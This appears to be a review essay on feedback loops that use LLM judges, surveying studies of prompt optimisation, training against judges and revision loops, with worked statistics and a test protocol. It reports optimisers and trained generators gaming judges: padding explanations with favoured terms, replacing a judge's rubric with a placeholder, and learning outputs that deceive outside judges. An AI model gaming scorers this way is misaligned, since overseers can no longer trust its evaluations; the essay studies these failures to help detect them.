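In automatic prompt optimisation, an optimiser model edits the prompt that a generator model will use for every later task. A program runs the generator with the edited prompt on a set of test cases and keeps the edit if the score has not fallen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes what went wrong when Wahi ran such loops for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

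In the compliance tests, human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the rules, which words were at fault and why. An LLM judge decided whether the generator's explanation matched the reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of those terms, and their pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The generator's precision in finding defects did not change.

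Wahi attributes the whole gain to vocabulary, which may go slightly too far because the judge had also been failing good explanations. In one case, the generator and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target that did not belong in a services agreement, but the judge failed the explanation for lacking a standard phrase. Some of the new passes may therefore be correct, even if the judge gave them for a bad reason. The samples are also tiny, with 9 to 19 cases in each compliance suite. In a suite of that size, 23.1% can only be 3 of 13. No number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates either cover different cases or pool several suites.

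Developers usually guard against overfitting by holding back some test cases. If the same judge scored those cases, they would not have exposed this change, because the boilerplate would raise the judge's scores on new contracts too. A held-out set can also be too small to show much. In the largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimiser could learn from and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the one generalisation claim worth defending.

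Another failure began with a wrong label. The program that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. An agreement without its mandatory tax clauses was therefore labelled compliant. The generator flagged the missing clauses, the judge followed the label and marked this as a false alarm, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Those rules were correct and every later contract needed them, so the wrong label did more damage than it would have in a loop that revises a single answer.

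The same danger exists when a developer optimises the judge's own prompt. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a code-review judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output, so it entered a 3 for every quality without reporting an error. Because 3 was closer to the typical human score than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program selected the broken prompt.

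Wahi later made a more careful attempt to improve this judge, using 54 code directories with reference scores from 1 to 5. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement, of 54 | Mean error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to counter leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
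| 3 | Score cap for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score cap for a similar leak in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no progress. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged and had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. A language model writes from left to right, so the judge then has its reasons in context when it scores, rather than only justifying a score it has already given.

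The improvement is five directories over the previous round but only three over the original rubric, and it comes from a single run. Senior engineers provided the reference scores for only 15 of the directories. A model tuned to match them scored the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement with another model. The final prompt agreed with 80% of the scores in the 15-directory subset used for tuning. If those 15 are among the 54, it matched only 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%.

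Putting reasons first takes little effort and is worth trying, but the test should be repeated with another model family, since all of Wahi's models came from one. Wahi is the report's only author, and outsiders can't reproduce the figures because the systems are not public.

An edit to a stored prompt that helps one task may hurt another, even when no judge is involved. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added a set of general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models and scored the outputs with fixed programs. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every check.

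| Task | Llama 3 8B, before and after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a strict format | 0, 2 | 4, 22 |
| Answering from supplied documents | 19, 22 | 26, 9 |
| Following format and refusal instructions | 20, 20 | 20, 17 |

The same rules that greatly improved Qwen's data extraction made its answers from documents much worse, while Llama's answers from documents improved slightly. These answers passed if they contained citation markers and certain expected terms, so Qwen may have left out citations without getting more facts wrong. Commey wrote the rules by hand, but an optimiser whose judge scored only data extraction would have kept them.

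### Rankings

A whole field can adapt to a judge even if no single optimiser causes it. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that this is happening in research on search engines and on systems that retrieve documents before answering.

Researchers validate a judge by checking that it ranks a group of systems in roughly the same order as human assessors do. They then use it to score new systems, assuming these resemble the systems used in the validation. But developers increasingly build an LLM judge into the system, for example to reorder retrieved documents or to filter training data. As more do so, systems shift towards outputs that judges score highly, and the old validation applies to fewer of the systems in use.

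Developers have a good reason to use a judge within their systems. Dietz cites work in which a judge called UMBRELA reordered the results of systems entered in TREC RAG 2024, a shared evaluation of retrieval systems. Human assessors then scored several of these systems higher, but an LLM judge can no longer measure how much they improved.

A small calculation shows how a well-validated judge can fail in this way. Suppose the judge approves 90% of relevant documents and 5% of irrelevant ones. In a collection where 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant, it agrees with people on 94.5% of them. Two older systems choose documents without a judge, and the judge has the same error rates on their results. A new system returns exactly the 135 documents that the judge approves, of which 90 are relevant and 45 are irrelevant.

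| System | Share relevant, according to people | Share relevant, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older system A | 70% | 64.5% |
| Older system B | 50% | 47.5% |
| New system with the judge inside | 66.7% | 100% |

The judge passes validation because it ranks the two older systems correctly. It then ranks the new system first, although people would rank it second. Nobody cheated, and building the judge into the new system did help, since only 10% of the collection is relevant. But every irrelevant document the system returns is one that the judge wrongly approves.

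Dietz argues that judges' agreement with human assessors holds only for the kinds of system used to validate the judges, whereas some researchers believe judges already agree with assessors well enough to replace them. Dietz also points out that if evaluators use several judges, or hidden labels and varied prompts, developers can build the same devices into their systems.

According to Dietz, human judgement is different because developers can't embed it as a reusable component in the same way. They partly can, by training a system on old human labels. New labels are harder to anticipate, which supports Dietz's proposal that people assess current systems in every evaluation cycle. The paper is a short position statement that relies on earlier studies of circular evaluation, and it doesn't measure how far any current ranking has drifted.

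### Trained models

How much a second judge helps depends on whether judges make the same mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this after training a model on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them without access to the correct answers. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds of this process, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions, using an answer key withheld from both the generator and the judge.

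The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The pass rate has two parts:

pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

Before training, the pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.716. The judge already accepted nearly all the right answers, so the pass rate could rise this far only if the judge accepted more wrong ones. In a control run where Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the proxy gap barely moved. This ties the inflation to the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

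The new wrong answers also misled judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The figures come from one of three training runs. Averaged over all three runs, the last row ends at 65%. When all three judges supplied the training signal, the share of wrong answers that all of them accepted still rose, from 41% to 73%. This supports Dietz's doubt that a panel of judges can replace independent evaluation.

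The size of the gap depends heavily on the experiment's design. Zhou stopped the generator from reasoning step by step, to keep its accuracy low. When Zhou allowed reasoning, on a related set of questions where the generator started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only 0.086. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou presents this as a bound, but it holds for any judge because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. When Gemma-3-12B was both generator and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

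Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer. This works here because the judge can solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason. On a coding task, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that couldn't solve most of the problems did slightly worse with the remedy. The method also needs answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most reports.

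Developers often use rubrics to train models on open-ended answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers without affecting the training. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

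With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a public medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the generator trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

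The rubric's flaws remained even with the stronger judge, however. The panel of three models preferred the model trained with that judge on 85.8% of prompts when comparing medical answers using the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when comparing answers without them. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, so longer answers had more ways to earn points. The clinical notes in Fatehi and colleagues' loop similarly became more complete and less like the selective reference notes.

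The HealthBench gain does not contradict this, because most HealthBench criteria also reward answers for including content. The panel's preference without a rubric is still a judgement by models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training only once in each setting. Ratings by doctors would show whether the longer answers were really worse.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how well it works in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned small Qwen3 judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which also served as the outside judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers directly reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9.

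Training against judges that scored without reasoning first eventually lowered the outside judge's scores, even as the training scores approached the maximum. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Training against judges that reasoned first raised both scores, but Liu and colleagues found on inspection that the generators had learned to produce outputs that deceived the outside judge as well. An outside judge can therefore fail as an independent measure when the judge used in training has learned from it.

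### Repairing the scorer, and a case where training helped

Developers can also look for a scorer's errors before training exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes a method for this called REFORM. The scorer is a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked and outputs only a number. REFORM uses the reward model's scores to steer a generator towards good answers that the reward model underrates and bad answers that it overrates. It then adds these answers to the training data with the correct ranking and retrains the reward model. On one dataset, REFORM added only 4,253 pairs to the original 42,537.

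The retrained scorer was, on average, less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly more by capital letters. Its accuracy at ranking unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Gemini rated generators optimised against it the same as before or slightly better on harmfulness. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim to have found every error, and they repaired the scorer only once, so the experiment can't show which errors further optimisation would exploit.

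Most revision loops use a prompted judge, which the developer does not retrain. The nearest equivalent to retraining is to add the known errors to the judge's instructions. Wahi tried this with score caps in rounds 3 and 5, and they brought no gain.

Training on a judge's scores can nevertheless produce a more useful model. In *ARISE-RL*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to do research and plan travel using online tools. A task writer produces a request and a list of criteria, and a solver attempts the request. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the solver receives partial credit plus a bonus for meeting them all. The task writer must consult a real tool before writing criteria that depend on one, and its reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts succeed.

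The average score on four benchmarks rose from 0.267 to 0.358 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.477 to 0.569 for a 9-billion-parameter one. Two of the benchmarks measure the share of criteria met, so they could miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The other two count completed tasks. On VitaBench, one of these, the larger model's average pass rate rose from about 26% to 42%, a gain that is harder to attribute to longer answers scoring higher. Tying the criteria to real tool results may have helped, much as access to the source material made Kumar and colleagues' judges more reliable.

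### What carries over from revising one answer

Selecting outputs by a judge's scores can make the judge overestimate their quality more, even without training. Zhou had an untuned Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. Choosing the program the judge preferred for each problem (best-of-*n* selection) widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A developer can therefore use best-of-*n* as a low-compute check for this problem before training against the same judge. The check would not reveal every problem, because training can also make new kinds of output common.

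Findings about written feedback apply less well here. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, false complaints did harm because the generator acted on them. In most of the training runs above, the generator learned only from scores or from accepted and rejected answers, so a badly worded comment could affect it only by changing those scores or decisions. Zhang and colleagues also used written feedback. A component called the coach wrote notes on the model's attempts, and they trained the model to behave more as it had with those notes, but only when the notes had raised its reward. Prompt optimisation is closer to ordinary revision, because the optimiser reads a diagnosis of each failure before it edits the prompt.

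Pan and colleagues' explanation, which relies on a shared history of drafts and reports, doesn't fit the training results. Zhou's judge saw only a question and one answer at a time, yet the share of answers it passed rose far above the share that were correct. Giving the judge a clean context may help within a conversation, but it doesn't protect against a generator whose weights have already adapted to the judge.

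Training also involves more optimisation than a short feedback loop. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the outside judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, as the generators found their deceptive strategy. A five-round loop gives a generator far fewer chances to find such a strategy, so failing to see one there is only weak evidence that training won't produce one. Long runs need repeated checks, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol that scores the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant bias doesn't change the gap between the two judges' scores, so a gap that widens between checks is better evidence of reward hacking than a large gap at the start.

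## Loops that improved the output, and how to test one

Some loops have improved their output on a measure other than the in-loop judge's score. Some of these reported gains deserve much more trust than others, because the measures vary in quality. The strongest includes a proof checker that applies fixed rules. The weakest uses the same model as the in-loop judge, with a different prompt.

### A proof checker that can overrule the judges

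Autoformalisation means translating an informal theorem or argument into a language that a proof checker can read. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and revised the translations. The proof checkers Lean and Isabelle tested their formal validity, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether they kept the source's meaning. It compared each formal statement with its source sentence, looking for missing claims and for symbols with no basis in the source.

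After each of up to five revisions, a program decides whether the new version replaces the one it has kept so far. Let *e* be the number of errors that the proof checker reports, so that acceptance means *e* = 0. The new version replaces the old one in any of three cases:

- It passes every check, including the judges', so *e* = 0.
- It has a lower *e*, even if the judges have found new faults in it.
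- It has the same *e*, and the judges' list of faults has lost at least one entry and gained none.

Because *e* never rises in any of these cases, a translation that the proof checker has accepted stays accepted, however bad the judges are. But on the mathematics problems the generator leaves out the proof, so acceptance means only that the statement is well-formed in Lean, and it may still state the wrong theorem.

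The researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under a separate prompt, as an outside judge of whether each translation kept the original meaning. In the table, a translation is correct if the proof checker accepts it and the outside judge considers it faithful. The figures are percentages of all problems, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet, undergraduate mathematics | 32.1 | 0.0 | +32.1 |
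| miniF2F, competition mathematics | 14.9 | 0.3 | +14.6 |
| e-SNLI, everyday inferences | 9.7 | 3.7 | +6.0 |
| ProntoQA, synthetic logic problems | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

On e-SNLI, the share of faithful translations went from 64% to about 63%, so the net gain of six points came from getting faithful translations past the proof checker, Isabelle. Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final versions, so at least 36% of them passed it even though the outside judge did not rate them faithful.

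The evidence on fidelity is better for ProofNet, although part of the gain there probably also comes from faithful drafts that Lean had first rejected. The full loop's final versions were faithful 75.6% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a loop that used a single unstructured critique. Unlike the other loop, the full loop also gave the generator hints about Lean's library, so the structure of the feedback may explain only part of the difference. None of the comparison runs asked the generator to revise without giving it feedback.

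Translations can still lose meaning under this design. In the first e-SNLI run, eight translations went from faithful to unfaithful, and in all eight the judges responsible for that kind of change raised no objection. Human annotators identified two more cases, in which a revision had added content to the premises. Adding a premise is an easy way to make a conclusion follow, but it changes the source's argument. The second case of the rule can also let meaning be lost, because it lets the proof checker overrule the judges. In the first ProofNet run, the researchers traced three losses of meaning to particular revisions. Two of the three happened this way, and the judges had flagged one of those two.

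The researchers measured the judges' errors against human labels on 100 first drafts. The check on individual statements missed 34% of the unfaithful drafts and wrongly flagged 15% of the faithful ones. The check for missing claims missed four of the six drafts that had left something out.

The program returns a first draft unchanged if it passes every check, so a correct draft can become wrong only if a check raises a false alarm. On e-SNLI, false alarms led to needless revision on 32.3% of all problems, and 3.7% ended up wrong. On ProofNet, they did so on only 3.7%, and none ended up wrong.

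### Gains that only language models measured

Judges usually evaluate one answer at a time. In *JAF*, short for Judge Agent Forest, Garg, Cheezum and colleagues (2026) let the judge compare answers to related cases. The cases were 315 cloud assets, such as virtual machines, each with 1 to 54 settings that a security scanner had flagged. The generator had to work out which software on each asset needed which of those settings.

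The judge reviewed each answer beside eight others. Four named some of the same software, and four came at random from the remaining assets, with a new draw in every round. If two answers contradict each other about whether a backup program needs a certain permission, the judge has a reason to recheck them. In the framework's full design, an answer that passes several rounds in a row is frozen, but the judge can still use it as a comparison for other cases.

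After five rounds, the evaluator accepted answers from the loop with joint judging more often and more consistently than answers from the loop whose judge saw each case alone. The second loop's answers improved by round 10 but still varied more. However, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B was the generator, the judge and the evaluator, and there was no outside record of the right answers. The evaluator also considered each final answer ten times, each time beside a fresh set of other answers, much as the joint judge had done. An answer revised to agree with other answers should do well when the same model makes that kind of comparison again.

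In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) used Qwen2.5-3B to propose research ideas on ten topics, refine some of them, and serve as the main judge. Four judges from other model families then scored 72 ideas on a nine-point scale and were not told how each idea had been produced. The refined ideas averaged 6.87 and the unrefined ones 5.31.

Qwen's preference for its own writing is unlikely to explain a gap of about 1.5 points. But the rubric gave credit for specific methods, datasets, baselines and metrics, and refinement can add these details without improving the idea. Zhang did not have experts rate the ideas or carry them out, and cites earlier work in which LLM-generated ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ideas did once researchers had tried them. Zhang also compared refining with not refining, so the result can't show what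 a judge's report adds.

The outside judges agreed much less about which way of choosing ideas for refinement was best. By Qwen's scores, the best method was to pick four varied ideas per topic and refine only those, which gave 23.7 strong, distinct ideas per run. Refining every idea in the final set gave 21.8, and skipping refinement gave none. Two of the outside judges also ranked the four-idea method first, but the other two ranked it lower, and on average the panel favoured refining everything. Refinement also reduced variety. Near-duplicates made up 2% of the unrefined ideas and 24% of the ideas when the model refined them all.

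Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInstructor*, come closer to isolating the report. Their judge comments on a research idea after looking up relevant opinions in a database built from 58,607 peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini revised ideas for three rounds, either with these comments or with only the request "Please improve your idea". The average score rose by 0.121 with the comments and by 0.068 without them, so the report's effect was

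0.121 − 0.068 = +0.053

The positive effect is encouraging, but it is tiny if these gains are on the ten-point scale the system uses elsewhere. The gain was larger with GPT-4o, at 0.203, but there was no matching control for that model, so the larger gain could come from better use of the comments or from GPT-4o being better at revising.

### When the scorer matters more than the number of rounds

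The recipe search in *Recipes for Creativity* is useful because its in-loop score and its final score measure different things. The generator, a Meta model with 17 billion parameters, wrote recipes for an American baking contest. A program discarded those that broke the contest's rules, and the in-loop scorer rated the rest, weighting the recipe at 70% and an accompanying story at 30%. The search kept candidates in several pools to preserve variety. High-scoring recipes from each pool became examples in the prompt for that pool's next candidates, so the generator received no written criticism and never edited a draft directly.

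Afterwards, four models scored the best recipe from each run on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The human comparison set was the winning entry and 29 random entries from the same contest. Repeated search raised the in-loop score from 4.00 to 4.71 out of 5, but the final creativity score stayed at about 4.1. This need not be reward hacking, since the in-loop scorer rated recipes as contest entries rather than on creativity. It does show that a loop can raise its own score without improving the quality the developer cares about.

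A second experiment varied the scorer's size and the generator's randomness over 180 recipes. Recipes chosen by a scorer with 17 billion parameters averaged 0.16 points lower on creativity than those chosen by one with 8 billion, with a standard error of 0.065. The larger scorer's model was also one of the four final evaluators, but any effect of that overlap should have favoured the larger scorer, so it can't easily explain the result. Still, scorer size and randomness together explained only about 2% of the variation in creativity, and no people rated the recipes. The finding is therefore weak evidence for preferring small judges, though it does support comparing several before building a loop.

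### Why agreement among judges is weaker evidence

Lean applies the same rules to every statement, however persuasive it looks. An error in Lean would be unrelated to the generator's training. Experts make mistakes, as the crop scientists did when they gave credit for economic advice without any economic data, but they can test a claim against things that neither model has seen. Language models have learned from much of the same text and share many preferences, so when several of them approve an answer, they may all be making the same mistake.

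Zhou's arithmetic experiment gives an idea of the size of the problem. Before any training, three judges from different developers accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted

0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76 ≈ 24%

of them. They actually accepted 44%. Asking one model ten times, as in the JAF evaluation, is weaker still. If the model wrongly believes that a backup program needs a certain permission, it may accept the same wrong answer all ten times, and its consistency will look like confidence.

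Comparing related cases has the same weakness. Garg and colleagues describe a similar method, Batch-of-Thought, that improved results in medicine and the humanities but slightly lowered them in mathematics. There, several answers could share a faulty derivation and so appear to confirm one another.

Adding a judge can even let more errors through. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* proves this for a loop that returns the first version to pass all its checks. Suppose the loop returns a wrong version on a share *w* of problems and a correct one on a share *c*. A new judge would reject a share *f* of those correct versions and pass a share *m* of the wrong ones. Once the loop requires the new judge's approval as well, the share of wrong versions it returns lies between

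*m* × *w* and *w* + *c* × *f*

With *w* = 10%, *c* = 70%, *f* = 15% and *m* = 34%, the result can be from 3.4% to 20.5%. The upper end is possible because rejecting a correct version forces another revision, and a later version may be wrong and still pass. If the new judge misses the same errors as the old ones, *m* is close to 1. It then catches almost none of the remaining errors but still rejects correct versions.

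### What the successes share

The more convincing gains come from loops with some source of information beyond the models' opinions, such as the proof checker or the instructions and documents that made informed judges useful. But an outside source doesn't guarantee a gain. The judge in Kim's table experiment had the original image, and the loop still made the financial tables worse by the reference's conventions. An outside check also covers only the properties it tests, so the e-SNLI translations could pass Isabelle's checks without becoming more faithful.

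Room to improve also helps, but only if the generator can use it. The first version of the autoformalisation study ran a similar loop with seven generators. On ProofNet, the loop raised the share of Llama 4 17B's translations that Lean accepted from 39.9% to 59.5%. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B had far more room to improve, but their shares rose only from 8.1% to 10.4% and from 12.1% to 14.0%, respectively. A weak first draft can mean the generator was careless, in which case feedback may help, or that it can't do the task.

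Many of the better designs also have a rule for keeping an earlier version. Such a rule would have helped with the rice advice, whose quality peaked at round 3, but the rule needs a reliable way to recognise the better version. Xu and colleagues' translation loop had one, but it relied on the model's own inflated scores. Freezing an accepted answer has a similar risk, because a wrong answer that passes becomes an example for other cases. The structure-preserving instruction that reduced severe losses in Kim's tables needs no judgement of quality.

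These patterns are too loose to predict whether a particular loop will work. Most of the studies also lack a no-report control, so some of their gains may come from revision alone. A developer therefore has to test the loop on its intended task.

### A test for any loop

The developer first runs the loop on a sample of real tasks and saves the output of every round, including round 0, along with the judge's reports and scores and the versions of both models. The developer can then see where quality peaked and test other rules for choosing an output without rerunning the loop. These tests are limited because a different choice at round 2 would have changed what the generator wrote at round 3.

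The developer also runs a no-report control that starts from the same first drafts and uses the same rule for choosing what to return. If the judge can approve a draft and end the loop, the control should revise only the drafts that the judge sent back. The control in Kumar and colleagues' arithmetic task did not do this.

An independent measure then scores the results of both runs. If the raters are people, they should not know which run or round a text comes from, and none of them should see two versions of the same item. They also need the source material, or they may reward invented details.

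In an invented example, a company runs a three-round loop on 200 help-page articles, and the judge and the blind raters both use a ten-point scale.

| Measure | Round 0 | Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, loop | 6.8 | 8.3 | +1.5 |
| Blind raters, loop | 6.7 | 6.8 | +0.1 |
| Blind raters, no-report control | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.3 |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the loop works well. The second row suggests a slight improvement, and the third shows that the articles would have improved more without the judge's reports:

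report's effect = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2

To find out how far chance could explain this, the company subtracts each article's final rating under the control from its final rating under the loop. Suppose these 200 differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√200 ≈ 0.085, and the 95% interval is

−0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.085, or about −0.37 to −0.03

The interval excludes zero, so the reports probably did some harm, though possibly very little. Meanwhile, the proxy gap grew from 0.1 to 1.5 points. The company can have the judge score the control's articles afterwards to see how much of the rise in the judge's score the reports caused.

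With 23 articles, the number of essays in Pan and colleagues' study, the interval would extend about half a point either way, which is too wide to detect this effect. Even with 200, a test would detect a true effect of this size only about two times in three, and the company would need about 280 articles to detect it four times in five. The interval also covers only variation between articles. The generator's random choices could produce a different average next time, as happened when Kim reran plain revision on the financial tables, so the company should repeat both runs.

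Averages can hide what the loop is doing, so the test should also count what each run fixed and what it broke. Suppose every article must state the correct refund deadline, and 150 of the 200 do at round 0.

| Run | Deadlines fixed, of 50 | Deadlines broken, of 150 | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 30 | 24 | 156 |
| No-report control | 22 | 6 | 166 |

The reports led to eight more repairs and 18 more errors. These counts are more useful than the average because they show that the judge helps with articles that need it. The company could read the 24 broken articles to see whether the judge's feedback called for the change or the generator made it while editing something else. If the feedback called for it, the judge may need the refund policy in its prompt. Otherwise, a program could copy unflagged sections from the previous draft, as Fatehi and colleagues did with clinical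 notes.

The remaining decision is when to stop. If the company rates every round on the 200 articles and reports the highest rating, that rating will be too high, for the same reason that best-of-*n* favours overrated drafts. With five equally good rounds whose average ratings have independent errors of 0.1 points, the highest average will be about 0.12 points above the true one, which is more than the loop's whole gain in this example. In practice the rounds share the same articles, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.

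The company should therefore choose the stopping round on a separate set of articles, with round 0 as one of the options, and use the 200 only to evaluate that choice. It should choose the control's stopping round the same way. It should run a new test whenever it changes the judge, generator or rubric, because any of these changes can affect which errors the loop makes and how early they appear.
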